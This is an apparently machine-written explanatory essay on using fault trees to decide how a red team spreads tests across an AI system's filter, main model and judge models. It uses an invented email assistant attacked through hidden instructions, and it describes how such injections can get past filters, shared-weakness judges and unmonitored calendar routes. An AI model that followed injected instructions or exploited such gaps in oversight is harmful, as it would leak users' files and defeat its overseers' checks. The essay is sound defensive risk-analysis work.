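# Using Fault Trees to Allocate Red-Teaming Effort Across the Components of an AI System

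## Fault trees, red-teaming and the budget problem

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one harm and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Engineers draw fault trees for missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and use them to calculate how likely the harm is and which parts of the system contribute most to it. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make a system cause harm. AI developers red-team their own models, and the systems they build around them, to find dangerous behaviour before other people do.

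Red-team tests take staff time and computing time, so a team can run only a fixed number, say 2,000, and must decide how to allocate them. The system might consist of an input filter, a large language model, a second model that checks the first one's actions, some hand-written rules and a person who reviews doubtful cases. The team could run all 2,000 tests on the complete system, divide them equally among the parts, or use most of them on the part it trusts least. Reliability engineering has methods for making this choice that start from a fault tree. Engineers designed these methods for hardware, however, and it is an open question how much of them still applies when the parts are trained models that may all fail on the same input.

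### A tree with three events

A component is any part of the system that a team can test separately, such as a filter, a model, a set of rules or a human reviewer. A learned component gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules.

The numerical examples use an invented system called the mail assistant, an AI that reads a user's email and documents and calls tools, for instance to open a file or send a message. A filter screens what comes in, and two judge models check each tool call before it runs. An outsider can attack the assistant by hiding an instruction in an email, perhaps to forward the latest contracts to a certain address, and hoping the assistant treats it as the user's own. For a first fault tree, we can include only the filter and one judge, and assume that the assistant follows every hidden instruction that reaches it.

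The top event, at the root of the tree, is the harm itself, in this case a leak of private files to an outsider. Its probability is measured per demand, meaning per occasion on which the system has to work. Here a demand is the arrival of one email with a hidden instruction in it, so the hazard probability is the chance that one such email leads to a leak. The team has to specify what counts as a demand, because if it counted every incoming email and one in a thousand were hostile, the same assistant would appear a thousand times safer.

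At the bottom of the tree are the basic events. These are failures to which the analyst gives a probability and which the analyst does not break down any further. This tree has three, with made-up probabilities:

| Basic event | Probability per hostile email |
|---|---|
| A: the filter lets the email through | 0.05 |
| B: the judge approves the harmful tool call | 0.01 |
| C: an outage has taken the filter and the judge offline, and the assistant keeps running without them | 0.0001 |

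The figures for A and B are miss rates. A miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a protective component lets through.

Gates join the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. While the checks are running, a leak requires misses by both the filter and the judge, so A and B go into an AND gate. An outage (C) is enough by itself, so the top event is (A AND B) OR C.

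The analyst multiplies the AND gate's inputs: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. For the OR gate, the analyst adds the two inputs and subtracts the chance that both occur, which would otherwise be counted twice: 0.0005 + 0.0001 − (0.0005 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0006. The assistant therefore leaks on about six in 10,000 hostile emails. Engineers usually leave out the subtraction when probabilities are this small.

The same result comes from the tree's minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, {A, B} and {C}. The set {A, B, C} would also cause a leak, but it is not minimal because A and B cause the leak without C. In a large tree, the list of minimal cut sets is often more useful than the drawing. A set with a single member, like {C}, identifies a part that has no backup if it fails.

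The numbers also show which improvements would reduce the hazard probability most. Halving the filter's miss rate would lower it from 0.0006 to 0.00035. Eliminating outages would lower it only to 0.0005, even though an outage defeats every defence at once. Reliability engineers turn such comparisons into importance measures, which quantify how much a basic event affects the hazard probability.

All of this depends on multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate, which is valid only if A and B are independent. Independence means that the judge is equally likely to miss an email whether or not the filter missed it.

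### Why not simply test the whole system?

An assembled-system test sends an input through the complete system and checks the outcome. It doesn't require a fault tree or an assumption that components fail independently, because the test includes any interactions between them. Few methods work better for common failures, but the team can't run enough tests for rare ones.

Suppose the team sends n hostile emails through the whole mail assistant and sees no leak. If the hazard probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make n clean results even less likely. Taking logs of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

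With 2,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0015. The true value might be far lower, but the tests cannot show it. If 10,000 hostile emails arrive in a year, a hazard probability of 0.0015 means 15 leaks. A team that wants to rule out more than one leak a year needs a bound of 0.0001, which takes 30,000 tests without a failure.

The mail assistant's hazard probability is 0.0006 by construction. In 2,000 tests of the assembled system, the team should expect 1.2 leaks and has about a 30% chance of seeing none. An estimate from so few events has a standard error of around 90% of the true value, so the team would learn little about the assistant from seeing none, one or three.

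Suppose the team instead splits the same 2,000 tests evenly between the filter and the judge. It should see about 50 misses by the filter and about 10 by the judge, enough to estimate both rates. The product of the two estimates has a standard error of about a third of its value. The outage figure needs no tests, since the team can take it from the service's logs. Component tests work much better here because each component fails far more often than the system does, but this advantage holds only if multiplying the two miss rates is valid.

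For the 3/n bound to apply to real use, the team must also have drawn its tests at random from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system receives in practice. Red-teamers instead pick the inputs most likely to succeed and change them when they fail. A leak found this way proves that a leak is possible but does not show how often leaks occur. Two thousand failed attempts by a skilled attacker are good news, perhaps better than 2,000 clean random tests, but no formula converts them into a probability for ordinary use.

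### Missiles, reactors and failure records

Fault trees originated in work on the Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile. In a guide to its use of the technique in aircraft design, Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving it in 1962 and reports applying it to Minuteman afterward. In a slide presentation on the method, Ericson (1999) reports that H. Watson and A. Mearns developed it to evaluate Minuteman's launch control system, starting in about 1961. One question for the Minuteman analysts was the probability of an unauthorized launch. They couldn't estimate this by waiting for such launches to happen, so they calculated it from the probabilities of failures in the system's parts.

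The nuclear industry took up fault trees next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, as the first large-scale application of fault trees to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. (The paper also places the method's origin in the nuclear industry, which does not fit the Boeing and Ericson accounts.) The analysts split a reactor accident into smaller events that they could observe, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities using the logic of the tree. From 1975 the NRC ran a course on fault trees for more than 200 of its staff and contractors, and in 1981 it turned the teaching material into a handbook that engineers in many other fields adopted.

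NASA was slower to adopt fault trees. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave a probability of mission success so low that the agency became reluctant to use such figures. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) records that the agency relied instead on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts take each part in turn and consider what would happen if it failed. NASA returned to fault trees after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986.

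The engineers in these industries had two things that a red team mostly lacks. Their parts failed in a few known ways, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and they had records of how often parts failed. Boeing's Minuteman analysts, for example, could look up failure rates for the missile's electronic parts in a company document. A language model has no comparable history. Developers replace it within months, and the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled well. In the mail assistant, only the outage, event C, is a failure of the traditional kind.

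Fault trees were never limited to hardware. Ericson lists software, humans and procedures among the things they cover, so a tree can include a human reviewer or a set of rules. Learned components are newer to fault trees. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems still make comparatively little use of reliability engineering and hazard analysis.

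### A regulatory demand without a method

European regulation now gives some of those developers a reason to make more use of it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. The relevant part, its *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

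Under Measure 3.3 of the chapter, signatories undertake to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" for each systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They must also take into account what they learn from model evaluations, and the chapter lists red-teaming as an example. Jackson and colleagues object that the Code does not define what the state-of-the-art methods are. They are right that it names no methods, but the chapter's glossary does define the term "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", going beyond best practice. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, which would cover fault trees and several rival techniques.

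Although the chapter covers models and not complete AI systems, a risk assessment under it may still need to consider components such as a filter or a judge. One of its recitals commits signatories to recognising that risk assessment should include the system architecture, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, because the architecture can change how well safeguards work.

The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposes in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that a measure should be feasible for providers to adopt, proportionate in its burden and open to independent scrutiny. Fault trees do well on scrutiny because an outsider can check each gate and dispute each number. This makes a bad tree easier to criticise, but it doesn't ensure that the tree is right.

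### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figure of 0.0006 is meaningful only if the analyst has listed the ways the mail assistant can fail and knows how those failures depend on one another.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* warns that a fault tree covers only one top event, and only the contributing faults that the analyst judges realistic. The calculation in effect gives a probability of zero to any fault the analyst did not think of. Suppose the mail assistant can also put the text of a contract into a calendar invitation, and nobody has connected the judge to the calendar. The tree above has no branch for that. Adding one can only raise the hazard probability, so leaving it out always makes the system look safer than it is.

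Jackson and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI than for reactors. They argue that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify the failure modes in advance. This assumption suits language models in open-ended environments poorly, they say, because the models' decision logic is opaque and they can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe with approval one response, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that guides assessors through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and surroundings, so that the search for hazards does not depend on which scenarios the assessors happen to think of. The framework produces bands of risk instead of single probabilities. It should catch some branches that a brainstorming session would miss, but it cannot show that no branches are missing, and a team that wants to divide 2,000 tests by calculation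 still needs numbers for the branches it has.

Dependence between failures is a separate problem that remains even when the list is complete. Engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures, in which several components fail from one shared cause, such as the loss of a power supply that feeds two pumps. When they know the cause, they can draw it as a separate event, as event C represents the outage. But two learned components can share a weakness that doesn't appear on any wiring diagram, for example because their developers trained them on similar text. They will then fail on the same input more often than they would if their failures were independent. There is a good deal of evidence for this tendency, which is known as coupling.

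The mail assistant's hazard probability depends heavily on whether the filter and the judge miss the same emails, even with their miss rates fixed at 0.05 and 0.01. If the judge misses only emails that the filter has also missed, both fail on 1% of hostile emails, and the hazard probability is about 0.0101, some seventeen times the earlier figure. If the judge catches everything that the filter misses, only the outage can cause the hazard, and the probability is 0.0001. The team cannot find out where its system lies in that hundredfold range by testing the filter and the judge separately, however many tests it runs.

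## Drawing the fault tree of an AI system

The three-event tree left out much of the mail assistant. It had only one judge and assumed that the central model follows every hidden instruction it reads. To allocate tests, a team needs a tree that includes every part it could test. The analyst builds this tree downwards from the harm, one layer of causes at a time.

### From one harm to five basic events

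NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* sets out eight steps, five of which come before the analyst draws any gates: stating the objective, defining the top event, fixing the scope, deciding how much detail the tree needs and agreeing on rules for naming events. The handbook reports that many trees go wrong because the analyst never checked the definition of the top event with the person who would use the result.

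For the full mail assistant, the top event is that a harmful tool call runs after the assistant reads a hostile document. A call is harmful if the user did not ask for it and would not have allowed it. Examples are the leak of private files from the earlier tree, a deleted folder, and a forged payment request. The demand is one hostile document, meaning an email or attachment with a hidden instruction. The tree covers one version of each model and prompt, with the filter and the judges running, so the developers need to check it again when they replace a model or rewrite a prompt. It excludes the outage, which the team could add back as another branch under an OR gate.

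Next, the analyst traces the route from input to harm. A document first goes to the filter. If the filter lets it through, the main model reads it and may propose a tool call. A gateway, which is ordinary code, sends the call to two judge models and runs it only if both approve. Some calls, such as calendar invitations, run without approval because nobody connected them to the judges.

The analyst then writes a local failure expression for each component. The expression gives the conditions under which the component's output is harmful, usually a bad input combined with a failure of the component itself.

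| Component | Basic event | Local failure expression |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | a: the filter misses the hidden instruction | a hostile document arrives AND a |
| Main model | m: the model follows the instruction | the instruction gets past the filter AND m |
| Judge 1 | j1: judge 1 passes the harmful call | the call reaches judge 1 AND j1 |
| Judge 2 | j2: judge 2 passes the harmful call | the call reaches judge 2 AND j2 |
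| Gateway | u: the call takes a route that the judges do not cover | the model proposes a harmful call AND (u OR both judges pass it) |

To join these expressions with gates, the analyst works down from the top event and looks only for immediate causes. The handbook's name for this is "think small". If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or a lack of water in the pipe behind it. A burst main in the street may be the explanation, but it belongs further down the tree.

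In the mail assistant, a harmful call runs if the model proposes it and no judge stops it. The model proposes it if the filter misses the hidden instruction (a) and the model follows it (m). No judge stops it if both judges pass it (j1 and j2) or if it takes a route that they do not cover (u). An analyst who jumped straight from "a harmful call ran" to "the judges made a mistake" would have missed u. The complete expression is:

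top event = a AND m AND ((j1 AND j2) OR u)

The gate between the judges depends on a setting in the gateway. If the gateway ran a call whenever either judge approved, one judge's mistake would be enough to let a harmful call through, and the gate would be j1 OR j2. The handbook also has a No Miracles Rule, which forbids the analyst from counting on a lucky breakdown. For example, a harmful invitation would not go out if the calendar service happened to be offline, but the analyst has to assume the service is working.

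To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst multiplies out the brackets, since AND distributes over OR in the way that multiplication distributes over addition:

top event = (a AND m AND j1 AND j2) OR (a AND m AND u)

The minimal cut sets are therefore {a, m, j1, j2} and {a, m, u}. Both contain a and m, so a perfect filter would eliminate the hazard, and so would a main model that never followed a hidden instruction. Perfect judges would not eliminate it, because {a, m, u} does not involve them. The team can work this out before estimating any probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which paths to harm a team should quantify first.

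Real trees are much larger than this one. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse fault trees, contains 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes each. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists size as a drawback of the method, along with the difficulty of representing time. Time matters for an assistant with a memory, because a hostile document might plant an instruction on Monday that the model follows on Friday while it reads something harmless. A tree that treats each document as a separate demand cannot represent this.

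### Causes that both judges share

The last step in drawing the tree is to look for possible common-cause failures. The handbook's warning sign is a minimal cut set that contains several events of the same kind, such as the failures of identical valves. One manufacturing defect could make all the valves fail together. The set {a, m, j1, j2} contains two judges, which might also fail from a shared cause.

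Suppose both judges run on the same base model. Let s be the event that the harmful call contains wording that any judge on this base model would approve, and let i1 and i2 be the mistakes that each judge makes for other reasons. Then j1 = i1 OR s, and j2 = i2 OR s. Both judges pass the call if s occurs, or if i1 and i2 occur together:

j1 AND j2 = s OR (i1 AND i2)

The minimal cut sets become {a, m, s}, {a, m, i1, i2} and {a, m, u}. When s occurs, the second judge adds no protection.

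A shared prompt should have its own event, because the developers may have given both judges the same careless exception. Shared evidence should have one too. If both judges read only the main model's summary of a document, one misleading summary can lead both to approve. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes another possibility, conformity bias, in which AI agents reinforce each other's errors when they should be checking them. This could happen in the mail assistant if judge 2 saw judge 1's verdict before giving its own.

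In *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, university lecture slides on fault trees for systems with AI parts, Kang says independence is a reasonable assumption for mechanical failures but hard to achieve in software, even when different teams write it. He leaves machine-learning components as a question for his students. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) allows analysts to multiply the benefits of separate controls as an approximation, but requires a joint model where the controls overlap.

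Drawing s is easier than measuring it. The team can read an outage from a log, but no log records whether a call contained wording to which a whole family of models is vulnerable. The five-event tree is still logically correct without s, because its cut sets list only which combinations of events are enough to cause harm, whether or not those events are independent.

### Failures in which nothing is broken

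The handbook gives the example of a drawbridge that rises because its operator gave the command at the wrong time. The handbook classes this as a fault rather than a failure, because the bridge is supposed to open on command. Event m in the mail assistant is similar. The model follows instructions in text, as its developers trained it to do, but an attacker wrote the text.

The car industry had to deal with this problem when it began to automate driving. Its main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, covered components that malfunction. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers revising the standard between 2016 and 2018 realized that a car could violate a safety goal even if none of its systems failed, because some equipment was not good enough for the conditions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, now deals with such "functional insufficiencies".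 *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the weakness is always there but produces a dangerous output only under a triggering condition, such as bad weather combined with an obstacle of unusual appearance. In the same way, event a needs both a weakness in the filter and a document that triggers it, so the filter may handle the next document correctly even though nobody has repaired it.

Not everyone thinks this calls for a new kind of analysis. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that faults in machine learning, whatever their origin, can only raise a component's error rate, and so cause one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take this form too, so existing methods should apply.

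"Judge 1 passes the harmful call" works as a basic event in the drawing, but its probability is less like that of a valve sticking. How often a valve sticks depends mainly on the valve and its working conditions, whereas a judge's miss rate also depends on which calls it receives.

The wording of each event therefore matters. According to the handbook, analysts should write the second input of an AND gate as "B given the occurrence of A" when the first failure changes the system, for example by switching in a standby pump. In the mail assistant, earlier failures change which inputs the later components receive. Judge 1 receives only calls that the main model proposed after reading documents that the filter missed, and these may be unusually well-disguised attacks. So j1 should mean that judge 1 passes a harmful call of this kind. A miss rate measured on a general collection of harmful calls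 estimates the probability of a different event.

The analyst must also decide where to stop dividing the system into components. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network into similar mechanical parts. It concludes that fault trees of component failures can be insufficient for AI systems. This objection is strongest against a tree meant to explain what happens inside a model. The handbook advises stopping at the level with the best failure data. For the mail assistant, that means treating each model as a single component that either produces a harmful output or does not.

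### A medical example and its AND gate

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied a method from radiotherapy to a simplified clinic. A scanner produces an image, a model marks suspected tumours on it, a physician interprets the result, and the patient receives treatment. Before drawing the fault tree, the authors carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, the part-by-part method that NASA once preferred. They scored each cause of failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect, then multiplied the three scores. The main results were:

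| Step | Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Model's prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model's prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Physician's interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physician's interpretation | Faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
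| Treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |

The scores are illustrative, and the paper questions whether multiplying them is meaningful at all. Taken at face value, the table suggests that the clinic should work on the model first. In the fault tree, however, the model can cause a patient to receive a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong AND the physicians overlook the error. Because of this AND gate, the paper says, the clinic could in principle focus all its quality assurance on the physicians' decision and make sure that they recognise every model error. It still advises clinics to have several barriers and to test the model regularly.

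The remark is correct as arithmetic. The gate's output has the probability

P(model wrong) × P(physicians overlook the error, given that the model is wrong)

and if the second factor is zero, so is the product. But the second factor describes physicians who have already seen the wrong output. The table contains an assumption about them. An error from a non-robust model scores 10 for difficulty of detection at the model's own step, where the authors imagine a treatment decision without an expert's review of the images. At the physician's step, faulty model output scores only 2.

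Research on readers of medical images suggests that a reader's chance of error depends on whether the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the results may not match those in a real clinic. Still, on these figures, a hospital that tested inexperienced readers only on cases the AI got right would enter an error rate of about 0.2 at the AND gate, instead of the rate of about 0.8 for cases the AI got wrong.

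*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared nine radiologists' readings of the same scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the three least experienced readers were certain that the spot was clear in 63.3% of their readings without AI, but in only 23.3% of their readings with it. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without AI. Dependence on the model varies between people, so a clinic cannot assume one value for all its staff.

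Hiding the output would not make the physicians independent either. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see it and in 38.8% if the AI ran unseen in the background, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The 38.8% is more surprising, since those doctors never saw the suggestion. The researchers had picked difficult cases, and some cases probably mislead doctors and models alike.

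A clinic that followed the remark literally would also have trouble testing its physicians. To find out whether they recognise the model's errors, it has to show them realistic errors, and it has to test the model to collect these. Similarly, testing a judge or a human reviewer in the mail assistant properly requires harmful calls that the main model actually proposed.

### Looking for missing branches

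The tree for the mail assistant contains u only because somebody thought of calendar invitations. The two main ways to look for missing branches are to work through a structured list of hazards and to attack the system without a list and see what happens.

The taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues is one such list. It includes a system's affordances, the actions its surroundings make available to it. For the mail assistant, these include every tool it can call. A team that checked whether the judges see each tool's calls would find the calendar gap in an afternoon.

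Karim and colleagues use a grid instead. They divide a system into seven layers (physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and time) and consider five kinds of failure in each: corruption, delay, omission, replay and "coupling abuse". This gives 35 combinations, which the analyst links into paths. Some are irrelevant to an email assistant, but the grid can still help the analyst find useful questions. For example, an analyst considering replay might ask whether an attacker could get the gateway to run an old call again using an earlier approval.

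Reid and colleagues provide a shorter list for systems of several AI agents. Besides conformity bias, it contains errors that cascade from one agent to the next, breakdowns in communication, "monoculture collapse" (agents on similar models failing on the same inputs), wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicts between the agents' goals. They argue that these systems need a separate list because a system can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. But they concentrate on unreliable agents inside one organisation, so a team worried about hostile outsiders needs other lists too.

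Open-ended search starts from attempts to make the system fail. In an early automated version, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to write test inputs for another and uncovered tens of thousands of failures. Some of its methods were good at producing varied inputs and others difficult ones, but the paper did not claim that they would find every serious problem. More recent tools generate whole scenarios for AI agents. The appendix to *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analyses 170 episodes in which agents built on 12 models behaved unsafely.

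A team with 2,000 tests should probably list possible failures before searching for them, because listing uses no tests. The list can include failures that nobody has yet managed to cause. Searching can then find failures that fit under none of the list's headings. Unlike listing, it also produces counts, which the team can use to estimate how much it has not yet found.

### How many tests to reserve for unlisted failures

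*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the Good-Turing estimate to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good about his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Suppose a team has sorted the failures it has found into types. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is the share of those failures whose type has appeared only once.

This works because any failure in the collection can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its type would be new exactly when no other failure in the collection shares it, so the share of failures whose type appears only once is how often the next failure would have been of a new type. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, contains the exact version. A type that makes up a fraction p of all failures appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the first n draws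 miss the type and the next one hits it. Summing this over all types gives the expected chance of seeing a new type after n draws. The estimate from n failures therefore strictly applies to the situation after n − 1, but the difference matters little unless n is tiny.

Suppose a trial search on the mail assistant produces 40 harmful calls:

| How the harmful call got through | Times found |
|---|---|
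| Both judges passed an email with an attachment | 15 |
| A calendar invitation carried the text | 9 |
| A link preview sent the text to an outside server | 6 |
| The assistant saved a file to a public folder | 4 |
| Six other ways, once each | 6 |

The estimate is 6/40, or 15%. The team adds all ten types to the tree and might then keep 15% of its 2,000 tests, or 300, for further open-ended search. Using the same percentage for the budget is only a rule of thumb, which assumes that new types of failure are no harder to find and no more harmful than familiar ones. The percentage may also be too high, since the team may already have added some of the unseen types to the tree from the structured list.

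Forty failures is a small sample for this estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that the estimate lies within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.83 for 40 failures, which rules out almost nothing, and still 0.11 for 2,000. The bound is worst-case, so the actual error will usually be smaller, but the team should treat its 15% as a rough guide.

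The method also assumes that failures are independent draws from a fixed source, but red-teamers rarely work that way. When an attack succeeds, they tend to try variations on it, so few types of failure appear only once and the estimate comes out too low. A search program rewarded for novelty makes the estimate too high. For the trial search, the team could decide beforehand how to generate attacks and not change this until the count is complete.

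The estimate also depends on what the team counts as one type of failure. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, four causes, such as weak reasoning about who has authority, account for 143 of the 170 unsafe episodes. The estimate would be 27/170, or 16%, if each of the other 27 had its own cause, but zero if they fell into a few larger groups. The team can use the fault tree to settle this, by counting two failures as the same type when the same branch would cover both.

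Even a good estimate measures only how common the unseen failures are, not how severe they are. A type that makes up one failure in 100,000 hardly affects the 15%, even if it empties the user's bank account. For failures like that, the team has to rely mainly on the structured list.

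## Estimating the failure probabilities

To calculate the hazard probability from the mail assistant's tree, the team needs a probability for each of the five basic events. It has no failure records, so it has to run tests, count the misses and decide how much to infer from the count.

### Weighting the tests by use

A filter that scans text may usually catch an instruction in the body of an email and often miss one in an image. Its overall miss rate then depends on the share of hostile instructions that are in images. Reliability engineers therefore divide demands into classes of similar difficulty, test each class separately and weight the results by the operational profile, which is how often each class occurs in use. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended using the profile to guide both development effort and testing.

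Suppose the team sends the filter 200 hostile documents of each of three kinds, with these invented results:

| Location of the instruction | Share of hostile documents | Misses in 200 tests | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the email | 60% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Attachment | 30% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Image | 10% | 80 | 0.40 |

The weighted miss rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.10. Pooling all 600 tests would give 110/600, or 0.18, which is too high because a third of the tests used images but only a tenth of hostile documents do. The weights can go out of date. If images rose to 30% of hostile documents and email bodies fell to 40%, the miss rate would be 0.17 even if the filter didn't change.

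*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this weighting to language models at several levels. For example, it combines results for Python and C++ into a figure for coding, then combines coding with other fields into a figure for the whole model. The estimate for a class with few tests also uses evidence from other classes in the same field.

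### From a count to an interval

A judge that passes 21 of 200 harmful calls has an observed miss rate of 0.105, but its true miss rate could easily be 0.08 or 0.14. Analysts often express this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), where α and β are its two parameters.

Updating a Beta(α, β) distribution with test results requires only addition. The distribution's density at a rate θ is proportional to θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹, and the probability of f misses in n independent tests is proportional to θᶠ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᶠ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters α + f and β + n − f. If the team starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, 21 misses in 200 tests give Beta(22, 180). The mean is 0.109, and 95% of the distribution lies between 0.070 and 0.155.

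The starting distribution, or prior, matters most when the tests find no failures. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues) gives formulas for this case that include the analyst's prior assumptions. After 100 tests without a failure, the priors Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1), neither of which is obviously wrong, give mean failure probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.03.

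Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore use a set of priors and report the range of answers. In their introductory example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 10, and both prior parameters can be anything from 1 to 3. They report means from 0.31 to 0.38, but the priors Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1) give means of 0.29 and 0.43. The range shows how much the answer depends on the prior, but not how far it might move if the team repeated the tests with new inputs, which the 95% interval measures.

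Both kinds of interval are too narrow if the tests are not independent, and red-team tests often come in families of similar prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends correcting for this with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 200 tests are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, as a single trial.

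The correction can be large. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, resampling whole groups of related trials instead of treating each trial as independent made the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, offer another approach for software that has passed every test. They build the analyst's doubts about independence into the calculation and derive conservative bounds from that.

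### Testing the later components

The main model sees only the documents that the filter missed. In the invented figures above, the filter misses 3% of all hostile documents as email bodies, 3% as attachments and 4% as images. Images are therefore 40% of what the main model receives, although they are only 10% of what attackers send. Suppose the model is also more likely to follow an instruction in an image:

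| Location of the instruction | Share of hostile documents | Share of those past the filter | How often the model follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the email | 60% | 30% | 0.02 |
| Attachment | 30% | 30% | 0.04 |
| Image | 10% | 40% | 0.08 |

With the weights in the third column, the model follows 5% of the instructions that reach it. A team that tested it on the original mix would measure 3.2% and understate the hazard probability by more than a third.

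The remaining inputs can be harder in ways that class labels don't capture. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four automated graders, models that decide whether another model's response is harmful. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of all test cases, but on only 17% to 30% of the cases that the other graders had all got wrong. The graders worked in parallel rather than in sequence, but a grader's accuracy on the full set would still have been a large overestimate of how often it caught the others' mistakes.

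Collecting the right inputs for the judges takes many documents. If the filter misses 10% of hostile documents and the model follows 5% of those, one hostile document in 200 produces a harmful call, and the team would need 40,000 to get 200 calls. The team could instead switch the filter off, let the model propose calls from the original mix, and reweight the results by class, which would take about 6,250 documents. That works if, within each class, the documents the filter misses are no more deceptive than the ones it catches.

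### The mail assistant's baseline

The full tree uses the following values, which replace those of the three-event tree:

| Basic event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a: the filter misses the hidden instruction | 0.10 | invented |
| m: the model follows it | 0.05 | invented |
| u: the call takes a route that the judges do not cover | 0.01 | invented |
| j1, j2: judge 1 or judge 2 passes the harmful call | 0.105 each | a published study of judge models |

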